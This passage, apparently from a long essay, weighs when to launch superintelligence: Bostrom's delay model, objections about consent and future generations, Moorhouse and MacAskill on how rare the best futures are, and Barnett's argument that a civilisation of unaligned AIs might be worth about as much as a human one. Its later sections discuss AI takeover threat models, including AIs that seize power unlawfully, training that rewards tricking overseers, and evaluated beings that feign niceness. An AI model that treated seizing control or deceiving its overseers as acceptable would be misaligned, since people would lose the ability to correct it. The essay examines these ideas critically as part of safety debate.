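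This correction matters at risk levels that some researchers consider realistic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% risk is a useful test case, although his estimate isn't the risk of any particular launch. At that risk, the best choice under the published model is to launch immediately. With the real death rate and the same safety progress, it is to wait nearly four years. Neither version includes discounting, which would lengthen the wait.

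### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom first objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a defense in advance, so that when readers take the paper as a case for rushing, he can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. A commenter tested how much the omission matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this raises the best delay from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

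Another commenter imagined earlier generations reasoning this way. A 5% chance of a 1,400-year life, with extinction otherwise, averages 70 years, so the simplest model would have favored taking it. If they had taken such gambles repeatedly, nobody would be here now. I think these objections show that the model alone shouldn't set policy. Its results still count as one consideration among several, which is all Bostrom claims for them.

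Haggstrom also objects that the model counts well-being and mostly ignores preferences. He expects ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, and some people might refuse because they doubted the offer. Bostrom does consider the wish to protect others, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. That argument covers only relatives who are already alive, and many people also want humanity to continue.

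The objection about consent is stronger. Whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, unlike a surgical patient, who decides for himself. Haggstrom wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that someone can analyze a patient's odds without making the patient's choice. That defends the analysis but doesn't give a company or government the right to act on it. A vote would not settle everything either, because a majority for delay would bind dying people who wanted to take the risk.

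### Killing 97% to save 3%

According to a footnote in the paper, the 97% risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. A commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, because the average of 42 years is more than 40.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to proceed, and that the killing would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. His first reply is right, but it accepts the main point, that a higher average lifespan can't by itself justify a launch. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing when people launch a system knowing that it may kill everyone. On inequality, the commenter noted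 that the survivors of the killing could at least have descendants. Gambling on a launch is therefore worse in that respect for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations.

The objection also applies to the more cautious models. Most people would reject a launch that was certain to kill a fifth of humanity, no matter how long the survivors lived. This doesn't show that every risk is unacceptable, since people accept small shared risks from many technologies.

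### Young and old

The best launch date for the average person is wrong for many people. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. His figures suggest a very wide gap. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so waiting a few years would barely shorten that person's expected lifespan. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of about 48% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Both would be better off with a launch now than with none ever, but they would disagree about how long to wait.

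Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving sooner, because they have less to lose and often less time left to live. The opposite view is that a life is complete at about seventy, so the old would have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the years they expect. That would favour launching later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable today because old age brings illness and loneliness, which AI medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

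This answers the claim that old people have little to gain. The conflict remains, though, because an early launch still exposes young people to a risk that they could reduce by waiting, while losing little.

### Medicine without a handover

People alive today mainly need better medicine, which might arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten does now. Preserving bodies for later revival could also justify a longer delay. He thinks there is some chance that existing techniques work, but hardly anyone uses them.

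Commenters complained that the paper never estimates how likely such advances are. Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to spread. That is a fair point about the next decade, but trials would presumably also slow the first treatments that a superintelligence designed. When he assumes that death rates fall sharply before the launch, the best pause in one scenario with a 50% risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.3.

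This reply weakens the case for an early handover more than the case for an early launch. A system could design drugs, and human doctors could test them, without AI deciding how countries are governed or when they go to war. Even Bostrom allows that the breakthrough might come from specialised uses of advanced AI that don't require full deployment. Some benefits, such as preventing wars, might need AI to have wider authority, but disease and ageing cause most of the deaths he counts. But a system able to cure ageing might also be able to seize control. In that case people would have handed over trust, in Kokotajlo's sense, even if they kept every important decision for themselves.

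## How much value a merely decent future would miss

The case for waiting needs a future in which advanced AI cured ageing and caused no catastrophe, which most people would probably call a triumph, to fall far short of the best one. Otherwise, choosing a better system would gain little. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that even a wonderful future could fall that short. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They doubt that this world would have even half the value of the best feasible future.

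Here, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a guarantee of it would be worse than a coin flip between the best future and extinction. So anyone who rates common-sense utopia at 5% of the best future's value must think that a 10% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. They add that someone could rank the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take, because it imposes a huge risk on other people.

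### Flaws that nobody notices

Since farming began, most people have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty. These practices came from moral beliefs more than from poverty, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. People with many different moral outlooks can find something comparable today. Opponents of abortion can point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, and anyone who cares about animals can point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms.

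These outlooks contradict one another, so they can't all be right about what has gone wrong, but the argument requires only one of them to be right. It shows less about how large the loss is, since a terrible wrong doesn't necessarily deprive the world of most of its potential value. Greater wealth might also end some of these wrongs. Factory farming could disappear, for example, if meat grown without animals became cheaper.

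Other flaws could survive in a rich and contented society. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds might live much worse lives than they could have. If digital minds get the vote instead, they could soon outnumber humans and control the state. Some views give special importance to human values, and on those views this outcome would lose almost everything of worth. People could also be wrong about what makes a life good, and might fill space with blissful minds that know nothing and love nobody. That future would be nearly ideal if only conscious experience matters, but it would have almost no value if knowledge and friendship matter too.

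The inhabitants might never notice such a mistake. A majority could ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs, and feel no loss. If a society stayed in one solar system, the people it could have created elsewhere would never exist to object. Caution alone can't prevent these mistakes, because often no option looks good on every reasonable moral view.

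### Five factors

One flaw can do this much damage if a future's value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Similarly, someone with a good job and a loving family but severe depression may have a life much closer to average than to the best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the idea with a simple model. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and that each is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half. Because the factors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

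(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

Most futures score even lower than that average. Half score below 1%, three-quarters below about 3.4%, and only about one in a thousand reaches 48%.

But the best feasible future in this model, at the 99.99th percentile, scores only about 0.64. Measured against that future, average quality is nearer 5%, and about one future in 160 has at least half as much value.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If value were the average of the five factors, the mean would be 50%. If the factors multiplied but always rose and fell together, because wiser societies tend to do better on all of them, the mean would be 1/6, or about 17%. If the factors were independent but never fell below 0.5, the mean would be about 24%. So the model shows how a future could do fairly well on most things and still be poor overall, but not how likely that is.

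Raising the average of any one factor by a given percentage raises the expected value of the whole by the same percentage. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, raising one factor's average from 0.5 to 0.505 would therefore be enough to justify a ten-year wait, even if nobody learned anything about the other four.

### Which moral views make the best futures rare

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if futures with at least half the value of the best one would be very rare unless people deliberately aimed for the best. On an "easygoing" view, such futures would be common.

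Total utilitarianism is fussy because it puts no ceiling on value. Twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way but left the other reachable galaxies empty would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy are probably far better than others. The direct evidence for this is thin. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but human memories are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that we don't need to be certain, because if some uses *might* be hundreds of times better than the rest, that possibility dominates the expected value.

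A view without a ceiling has a strange consequence. It rates a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people conclude that value must have an upper limit. But a ceiling makes a view easygoing only if it works in a particular way:

- **A ceiling on the value of the whole universe.** The universe is so large, and so likely to contain other civilisations, that humanity could change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually levels off is almost straight. In practice this view is as fussy as one without a ceiling.
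- **A ceiling on humanity's contribution, with good and bad things counted separately.** Suppose one star system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the ceiling, and one star system of equally bad things gets halfway to an equal limit on the other side. If a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach but devotes one part in 10²² to bad things, it loses half of the best possible value. This view is fussy about suffering.
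- **A ceiling on humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad things from good.** A future could contain a great deal of suffering and still come close to the ceiling. This view is easygoing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the last view implausible. It implies that if a future contained a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by good elsewhere, adding one happy star system would make that future mostly great. This is a serious problem, but views without a ceiling face the 0.001% gamble, which seems at least as hard to accept. The argument also leaves out moral views that can't rank every pair of futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that excluding these views is a substantial assumption, and many ordinary people probably hold them.

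People who are unsure which view is right face a further difficulty. In one of the essay's examples, they must choose between a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst possible dystopia. The options score as follows under three views, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1.

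| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Combining the three views requires a common scale. If the gap between extinction and the best future is set to the same size for each view, the cautious option wins easily. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that scale because it makes a moral view's influence depend on astronomical discoveries. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which on this scale would have cut the weight of the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it had been. Of the two methods they find more plausible, one slightly favours the cautious option and the other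 strongly favours the ambitious one, so the methods differ on whether to gamble on a much better future, which is close to the question that a handover raises. Both give more weight to views without a ceiling, so a mixed view is probably fussy.

### Two theories of population

Two moral views can agree that the best future is rare but disagree about which future it is. Critical-level theories, unlike total utilitarianism, hold that a new life makes the world better only if its well-being exceeds some positive level, and that a life below that level makes the world worse. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the best world on a critical-level theory might be only about 1% as valuable as the best possible world by total utilitarian standards. The total utilitarian's ideal world could be worse than nothing on a critical-level theory.

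In a hypothetical example, the critical level is 5, and the same resources can support either 10,000 lives with a well-being of 1 or ten lives with a well-being of 10.

| World | Total utilitarian value | Critical-level value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lives at 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 × (1 − 5) = −40,000 |
| 10 lives at 10 | 100 | 10 × (10 − 5) = 50 |

If these are the best possible worlds under their respective theories, a total utilitarian values the small, happy world at 1% of the maximum. A critical-level theorist considers the crowded world 800 times as bad as the small one is good.

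Dividing space between total utilitarianism and the critical-level theory doesn't help much. If total utilitarians controlled more than about 1/800 of the resources and used them as they thought best, the whole future would have negative value on the critical-level theory. A single shared world could score at least half the maximum on both theories only if its average life was within about 1% of the critical level, which may not be possible.

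The conflict depends on low-welfare lives producing much more well-being from the same resources than happier lives would. If those resources could support 1,100 lives at 10, both theories would prefer that world to the other two. Nobody knows how many resources a very happy digital mind will need, so engineering might resolve some of this moral disagreement. The length of lives could cause a similar conflict. A civilisation might create huge numbers of digital minds that are happy but run only long enough to finish one task. Each might have too little well-being over its lifetime to reach the critical level.

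This example gives people a reason to wait before letting an AI wholeheartedly pursue any one theory of population. It also shows that trying to create the best future can be worse than not trying, because if the critical-level theory is right, an ordinary decent future would be far better than a perfectly executed total utilitarian one.

### Whether people or AIs would come to agree

A rare outcome can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people would aim for the best future. They would do so most directly if most people with power came to hold the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. If that were likely, even a dictator might produce an excellent future.

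The essay doubts that people with different values are likely to agree on what the best future would be. They agree today about health and wealth mainly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might then want to become a mind in constant, featureless bliss, which someone who values achievement would consider a waste. People may also agree now because they have thought little about what they value. Further thought could separate their views, just as two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

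Past moral progress offers only limited reassurance. Many victims of injustice won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. The spread of liberal values may also have depended on conditions that advanced AI would end, such as an economy that needs educated workers.

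Billionaires' current giving doesn't suggest that great wealth would lead people to devote nearly everything to others, though it might make them more generous, because someone who already owns a galaxy gains little from a second one. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of the income that the essay estimates their $16 trillion would earn. That comparison understates their generosity because they save most of their income, and giving may account for 20–50% of what they spend.

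AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and follow arguments much further than any human. But even two people who became convinced that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them with the fewest resources. If there are moral facts, good reasoners may discover them, but the truth could be so alien that people would rather not act on it, or even learn it. If there are no such facts, people can follow their own considered values, but there is little reason to expect those values to match.

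Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems would do better than people, partly because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. This is a reasonable hope if there are moral facts and the systems care about them. If there are no moral facts, systems that start with different values have no more reason to agree than humans do. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a middle case, in which humans would agree with one another after reflection but AI systems wouldn't agree with them. It finds this less likely than either broad agreement or almost no agreement, because shared human preferences seem too vague to pick out such a precise target. If so, keeping humans in charge would not by itself make most of the missing value achievable.

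### Trade between different values

The best future may not require everyone to agree. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way while the minority take every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also share resources. If some people value only bliss and others only wisdom, they might create minds that have both.

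Forethought's essay considers this the most likely route to a mostly-great future, but only under certain conditions:

- At least a small minority, perhaps one person in a million, must reach the correct view and be willing to spend most of their resources on it.
- Power must be spread widely enough for that minority to have something to trade.
- Groups must be able to make agreements that hold, and majorities must not ban what minorities value most.
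- Nobody may gain by threatening to create what others find terrible.

Even then, trade works poorly between two groups that both want as much of the universe as possible. People who worship different gods may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from one with each other, because no act of worship can serve both gods. If the correct moral view puts no upper limit on value, its supporters may have to compete for distant galaxies with others who want to fill them with monuments or copies of themselves.

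Threats could do more damage than failed trades. Suppose groups devote 1% of all resources to carrying out threats, in the worst way possible, and use the other 99% perfectly. If good and bad things count equally, the future still reaches 98% of the best possible value. If bad things count 100 times as much, its value falls below zero (99 − 100 = −1). The essay concludes that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on all the views it considers that put a ceiling on value, but probably not on views without a ceiling.

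This gives people something more specific to wait for than a complete theory of the good. They could use the time to work out enforceable contracts, protections against extortion, and rules that stop a few people from claiming all of space. But these would have to be in place before the most important decisions are made, and MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that such decisions may come soon and have lasting effects.

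### What the doubts do to the case for delay

The estimates of how much value a decent future would miss are guesses not derived from data, and it's hard to see what data could settle them. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about agreement and trade moved him close to 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise, which would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. Together, these put the unguided world below 1% of the best world's value.

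The table shows how much the guesses matter. Suppose waiting raises the chance of the best future by one percentage point and otherwise leaves people with the same decent future. The last two columns show the longest wait that this gain could justify.

| Quality of the decent future | Gain in expected quality | Longest wait at a 0.1% yearly hazard | Longest wait at a 1% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
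| 1% | 99% | 690 years | 69 years |
| 10% | 9% | 86 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 1% | 10 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 year | 6 weeks |

For a wait of a decade or less, the disagreement between 1% and 10% hardly matters unless the hazard is high, but the one between 10% and 90% matters a great deal. This larger disagreement depends mostly on whether value has a ceiling.

If common-sense utopia already reaches 90% of the best possible value, people have much less reason to wait for something better. Even a guaranteed perfect outcome could justify waiting only about 105 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or about ten years at 1%. MacAskill's comparison between avoiding catastrophe and improving the future also reverses. With an 80% chance of survival, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 18% of the best possible value, while perfecting the future would add only 8%. Someone with this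 view could still support a delay, but mainly to prevent the handover from ending in disaster. They would probably hand over as soon as the risk from waiting outweighed the benefit of further safety work, without waiting for philosophers to agree.

Knowing that the stakes are large also doesn't help anyone decide what to do if nobody can identify the best future. A commenter on *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, an online summary of the first essay, noted that people don't agree on what "best" means. MacAskill answers that people can aim for what he calls "viatopia", a society that is good at finding its way, even if they don't know where it should end up. Such a society would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions.

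That answer supports waiting only if such a society would learn something useful or bargain better than people can today. If later generations were just as uncertain and divided, the expected quality of a handover wouldn't rise, and each extra year would only add risk. Uncertainty about the best future is still a good reason not to let any AI pursue one moral theory without limit, whether the handover comes early or late.

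## Whether an AI civilisation with unchosen values would be worth less

The best future is a narrow target, and both unaligned AIs and people could easily miss it. The choice of system matters only if a future run by AIs whose aims nobody chose would be worth clearly less than one run by people or by successors they picked. Barnett, who counted the lives a pause would lose, argues in essays from 2024 and 2025 that a total utilitarian has no strong reason to expect a civilisation of unaligned AIs to be worth less than a human one.

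### Replacement or extinction

An AI that killed everyone could still settle the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave nobody on Earth to settle them. Barnett thinks people overlook this difference when they use Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste to defend delaying AI. He agrees that an AI takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed, but he sees it as closer to one generation replacing another than to the end of civilisation.

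At Bostrom's exchange rate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay. If a takeover future were worth half as much as a human one, the same cut in takeover risk would be worth about five million years, and if it were worth 99% as much, about 100,000 years. So if delay lost only galaxies, Barnett's point would defeat the case for a ten-year wait that achieved this cut only if the AI future were no more than about one part in a million worse than the human one. The background hazard makes the loss from waiting much larger, so whether to wait can also depend on a moderate difference in value between the two futures.

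Barnett argues that the two futures may be equally good, starting from the impartiality of total utilitarianism. If well-being includes getting what you want, giving AIs human preferences adds no value by itself, since AIs with other preferences could satisfy those instead. Alignment would still matter to a total utilitarian if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, but Barnett finds both claims weak.

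He points out that many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in octopuses and humans, it is probably not a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which doesn't require biology. Since aligned and unaligned AIs would probably go through similar early training, he sees little reason to expect only the aligned ones to be conscious.

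Few humans are total utilitarians about creating other conscious beings. Apart from having children, most people show little desire to add happy beings to the universe, and they breed animals mostly to eat them. They also like to keep wild places wild, even where a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds. Barnett expects aligned AI to serve mainly the consumption of people already alive. The AIs doing this work would be conscious if conscious workers were cheaper, whether they worked for humans or for an unaligned system. A small, very rich human population might also have less total well-being than a huge population of poorer AIs.

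Developers train AI on vast amounts of human writing, so he also expects even unaligned systems to absorb human ideas about what matters, though perhaps not human preferences. He therefore rejects the usual picture of an unaligned AI as a machine with random aims, such as turning everything into paperclips.

A critic complained that Barnett had no evidence that the two civilisations were comparable in value. Barnett answered that the uncertainty was symmetrical and that people should suspend judgement. But ignorance doesn't show that the two are equal. Suppose the AI future is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as the human future or a tenth as much. Then the AI future is worth 5.05 human futures on average, but the human future is also worth 5.05 AI futures on average. Whichever future is used as the unit looks worse, so we can't tell from ignorance alone which is better.

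### Barnett's three moral views

Barnett's conclusions about delay depend on which of three moral views a person holds.

| Moral view | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with a long-term focus | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly about neutral if the delay is for alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
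| Concern for people alive now or soon | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three |

On the second view, delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years would be acceptable if it cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die early. Barnett rejects this view because it favours a species over the individuals in it. In 2025 he added that the usual case for delaying AI seems to depend on this preference, even though its supporters present it as utilitarian. The one-in-three threshold comes from Jones's model of growth and extinction. It is much too high if people's preferences are more cautious than log utility implies, as his critics argue.

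The table leaves out people who value friendship, understanding or variety, no matter who has them, and who doubt that AIs would value them too. One critic made this objection, saying that we are the only guide to our own values. Barnett asked whose values these are, since individuals, the present generation and the species all want different things. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds.

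I don't think the substitution works against a subjectivist, who has no better standard than their own. But it does expose a gap in the argument, because someone who would trust strangers with the future but not an AI needs a reason to think the strangers' values, after reflection, would be closer to their own than the AI's would.

### Children and corporations

In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano criticised the idea that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever the AIs choose to do. He thought it came from picturing AIs as children. He considered it just as accurate to compare them to corporations, though he thought neither comparison was remotely accurate. If we can imagine automated children spreading through space and making strange art, he argued, we can also imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit.

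*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on Christiano's essay written partly with GPT-4, explains where the comparisons of AI to children and to corporations fail. Children share our biology, tend to develop empathy, and can't be copied a million times. Corporations have no experiences of their own and operate under laws that states enforce. The comparison with corporations still weakens Barnett's argument from training data, because a corporation consists of people and operates through human language, yet it can pursue a goal that none of those people would want the universe devoted to.

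Christiano also distinguished between an AI that deserves moral concern and one that would be a good successor. Most people think it is wrong to torture a dog, but they wouldn't put a dog in charge of the future. Conversely, an AI with no experiences could be a good successor if it ran a future full of flourishing people. Barnett connects the two by adding up well-being. He argues that if enough AIs deserve concern and get what they want, their future is good even if nobody would have chosen their aims.

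That step works only if the AIs' lives can go well or badly for them. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen asks whether a being needs welfare in this sense to have moral standing, since some of our duties to other people are to respect them, not to improve their lives. If an AI could deserve respect without having any welfare, enslaving it might be wrong, but a galaxy full of such AIs would add nothing to the total welfare that total utilitarians want to maximise.

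### A civilisation in a simulation

To show that an unaligned AI could still be a good successor, Christiano described a deliberately implausible way to build one:

1. Simulate the Earth and let evolution run, starting again as often as necessary, until it produces a civilisation as intelligent as ours.
2. Stop just before its inhabitants reach our level of technology, and test whether they are "nice".
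3. If they pass, show them the real world and give them control of it.

Nobody would have designed these beings to do what humans want, so they would be unaligned. But they would have evolved in societies, as we did, and might well have art and friendship. They would also have some advantages over us. They might run a thousand times faster than biological people, they could survive ecological disasters on Earth, and they wouldn't think more slowly than the AIs they built.

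We would hand over control only to a nice civilisation, meaning one that would do the same for others. It would give control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction, and it would check whether that successor was nice. Christiano based this test on the golden rule. If many civilisations followed the policy, each might lose its own world, but some would gain other worlds, and the universe as a whole would go to civilisations willing to cooperate.

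A commenter thought predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could also test the aliens under many conditions. Other problems seem harder to solve. The aliens might realise they were in a simulation and pretend to be nice, and the experiment could cause enormous suffering in the civilisations that failed. A commenter on *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned* added that competition might later favour AIs without social instincts, which the aliens could build or turn themselves into.

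Christiano's aliens would be unaligned in the sense that they would follow their own wishes rather than try to carry out ours, though one could object that a civilisation we would be happy to hand the future to is aligned in every sense that matters. His example's main weakness is that it gives little reason to trust the unaligned AIs that companies might build, which wouldn't have evolved in societies or passed any test of niceness. Christiano still preferred aligned AI because it keeps other options open, and he treated a good unaligned successor as a fallback. His best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy is which AIs would be good successors.

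### Value on purpose and value by accident

The most important reply to Barnett is that he is wrong about where value will come from. One critic, who works on preventing AI takeover, expects nearly all future value to come from people deliberately trying to create it, and very little to arise as a side effect of ordinary consumption. This wouldn't require most humans to be utilitarians, because a thoughtful minority could buy computing power cheaply while the rest competed for fashionable land and the prettiest stars.

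Suppose that resources produce 100 times as much value when people use them to create the best lives they can as when they are used for other purposes. If a human civilisation devotes 10% of its resources to that goal, it achieves 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9% of the maximum possible value. An AI civilisation that never pursues the goal achieves 1%. If deliberate effort were only twice as productive, the figures would be 55% and 50%, and it would hardly matter whether humans or AIs were in charge. The critic thinks that even two groups trying to create good experiences could easily differ by a factor of 100 in the value they produce, because they might disagree about which experiences are best.

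Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind, so an AI that gave itself intensely good experiences would add as much to the total as an altruist who created another mind to enjoy them. The critic answered that purely selfish beings don't create many more beings, so ten billion selfish humans would make very poor use of a galaxy. The critic also expected training to make AIs want particular results in the outside world and care little about their own experiences. If that is right, an AI civilisation's well-being would depend on whether its goals happened to require happy minds.

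Another commenter described a toy model with a million possible sets of moral values. In it, humans hold 1,000 of them, including the commenter's own, and AIs hold 1,000 chosen at random. If each group's 1,000 sets get equal shares of resources, the commenter's values control a thousandth of the human future. There is only a one-in-1,000 chance that any AIs hold the commenter's values, so on average those values control a millionth of the AI future.

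The model's result depends almost entirely on the random choice. Barnett thinks it is very uncertain whether utilitarian values are peculiar to humans or ones that many intelligent beings would arrive at. If there were a 50% chance that the AIs' values included the commenter's, the human future would be only twice as good by the commenter's standard. The model does show that sharing human concepts isn't enough. Both groups choose from the same million values, all built from human moral ideas, and the AIs still almost always miss the ones the commenter cares about.

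### Conscious paperclip makers

Barnett illustrates his view with a civilisation of conscious AIs who enjoy making paperclips. He doesn't consider their wish for another paperclip much less worthy than a person's wish for a luxury watch. Satisfying either can make someone's life go better, however pointless the object is.

How much such a civilisation is worth depends on what makes a life good. If only pleasure matters, AIs that are content making paperclips are as valuable as equally content humans, but perhaps not if friendship and knowledge matter too. The AIs seem to fare best on the view that welfare consists in getting what you want, but some philosophers who hold this view count only desires about one's own life. On their account, a desire for the universe to contain more paperclips wouldn't count, so fulfilling it might not benefit the AI that has it.

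The civilisation might also contain few happy minds. Barnett's paperclip makers want paperclips and have no particular wish for more paperclip makers. If they turned 99% of their matter into clips and used 1% to run happy minds, their civilisation would have 1% of the well-being of one that used everything for equally happy minds. A single system might even run the whole operation, which could leave one satisfied being where there might have been 10³⁸. Even that happiness might not last, because if workers who felt nothing made clips faster, a civilisation that cared only about clips would have every reason to switch to them.

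Christiano made this point more generally in the discussion of his essay. He thought that people who weren't happy for an AI to get what it wanted would be unlikely to get much value from it by luck, because nobody would be optimising for that value. So the example of conscious paperclip makers is a good reply to the claim that strange aims make a future worthless, but it doesn't show that such a future would be nearly as good as a human one.

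### What today's models can show

Today's AI models provide some evidence about the values that training on human data produces. Language models first learn to predict human-written text. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for against AIs being slightly* says that a model at this stage simulates human behaviour with about the range of kindness found on the internet, depending on the prompt. Developers then train the model further to behave well. One participant in a related debate would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human.

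A randomly chosen human is a poor standard, so that comparison isn't absurd. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it far from obvious that developers should align AI with human preferences, since some humans are sadists. People's moral views also look much less reliable when circumstances change. An ancient Egyptian would probably be appalled by much of present-day morality.

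But an AI's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with control of the galaxies. Barnett himself notes that many people, if asked what they would do as dictator of the world, would describe something quite different from what they would actually do. He uses this to argue that AIs aren't unusually untrustworthy, but it also means that nobody can learn much about a future ruler, human or AI, by asking it questions.

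Later systems may also learn differently. The critic who expected little value from takeover estimated that models of the time learned from 10–100 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Reading 100 trillion tokens at one per second would take about three million years. The critic then imagined a system given 100 million years of such reading, much of it low-quality, followed by intense training that rewarded results and so favoured systems that tricked their overseers. The critic expected something less bad, but the example shows how human text could shape a system's concepts while later training shaped its aims.

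Takeover would also select for ruthless AIs. Suppose that 90% of advanced systems are decent and 10% are ruthless. If a decent system has a 1% chance of seizing power and a ruthless one has a 50% chance, about 85% of the systems that take over will be ruthless. Tests showing that most models are kind would then be weak evidence about the ones that end up in charge. Barnett doubts that a takeover would be strong evidence of bad values, partly because the word "takeover" is vague enough to cover European imperialism. But the critic meant an AI coup that breaks the law or bypasses the normal transfer of power, and in that case the inference to bad values seems reasonable to me. It is much weaker for a handover by consent, unless the system won that consent by deception.

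### If nobody knows which minds are conscious

Someone might be sure that humans are conscious but only 70% confident that unaligned AIs would be, which seems to favour a human future. Barnett replies that the AIs might be more conscious than we are, or more efficient at producing well-being. At 70% confidence, a future of conscious AIs would need to be worth only about 1.43 times as much as the human one for the two options to have the same expected value.

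For a total utilitarian, the general doubt about whether digital minds can be conscious matters little. By Bostrom's estimates, the stars in our supercluster could support about 10¹⁵ times as many digital minds as biological people, so even a 1% chance that digital minds can be conscious accounts for almost all the expected value. If they can be, both civilisations could contain enormous numbers of them, so the doubt lowers the value of both futures by about the same proportion. The doubt matters more to someone who thinks that value has a ceiling. If a modest number of biological people could produce most of the possible value, and there is a 30% chance that the AIs feel nothing, then handing them the future carries a 30% chance of losing nearly all that value.

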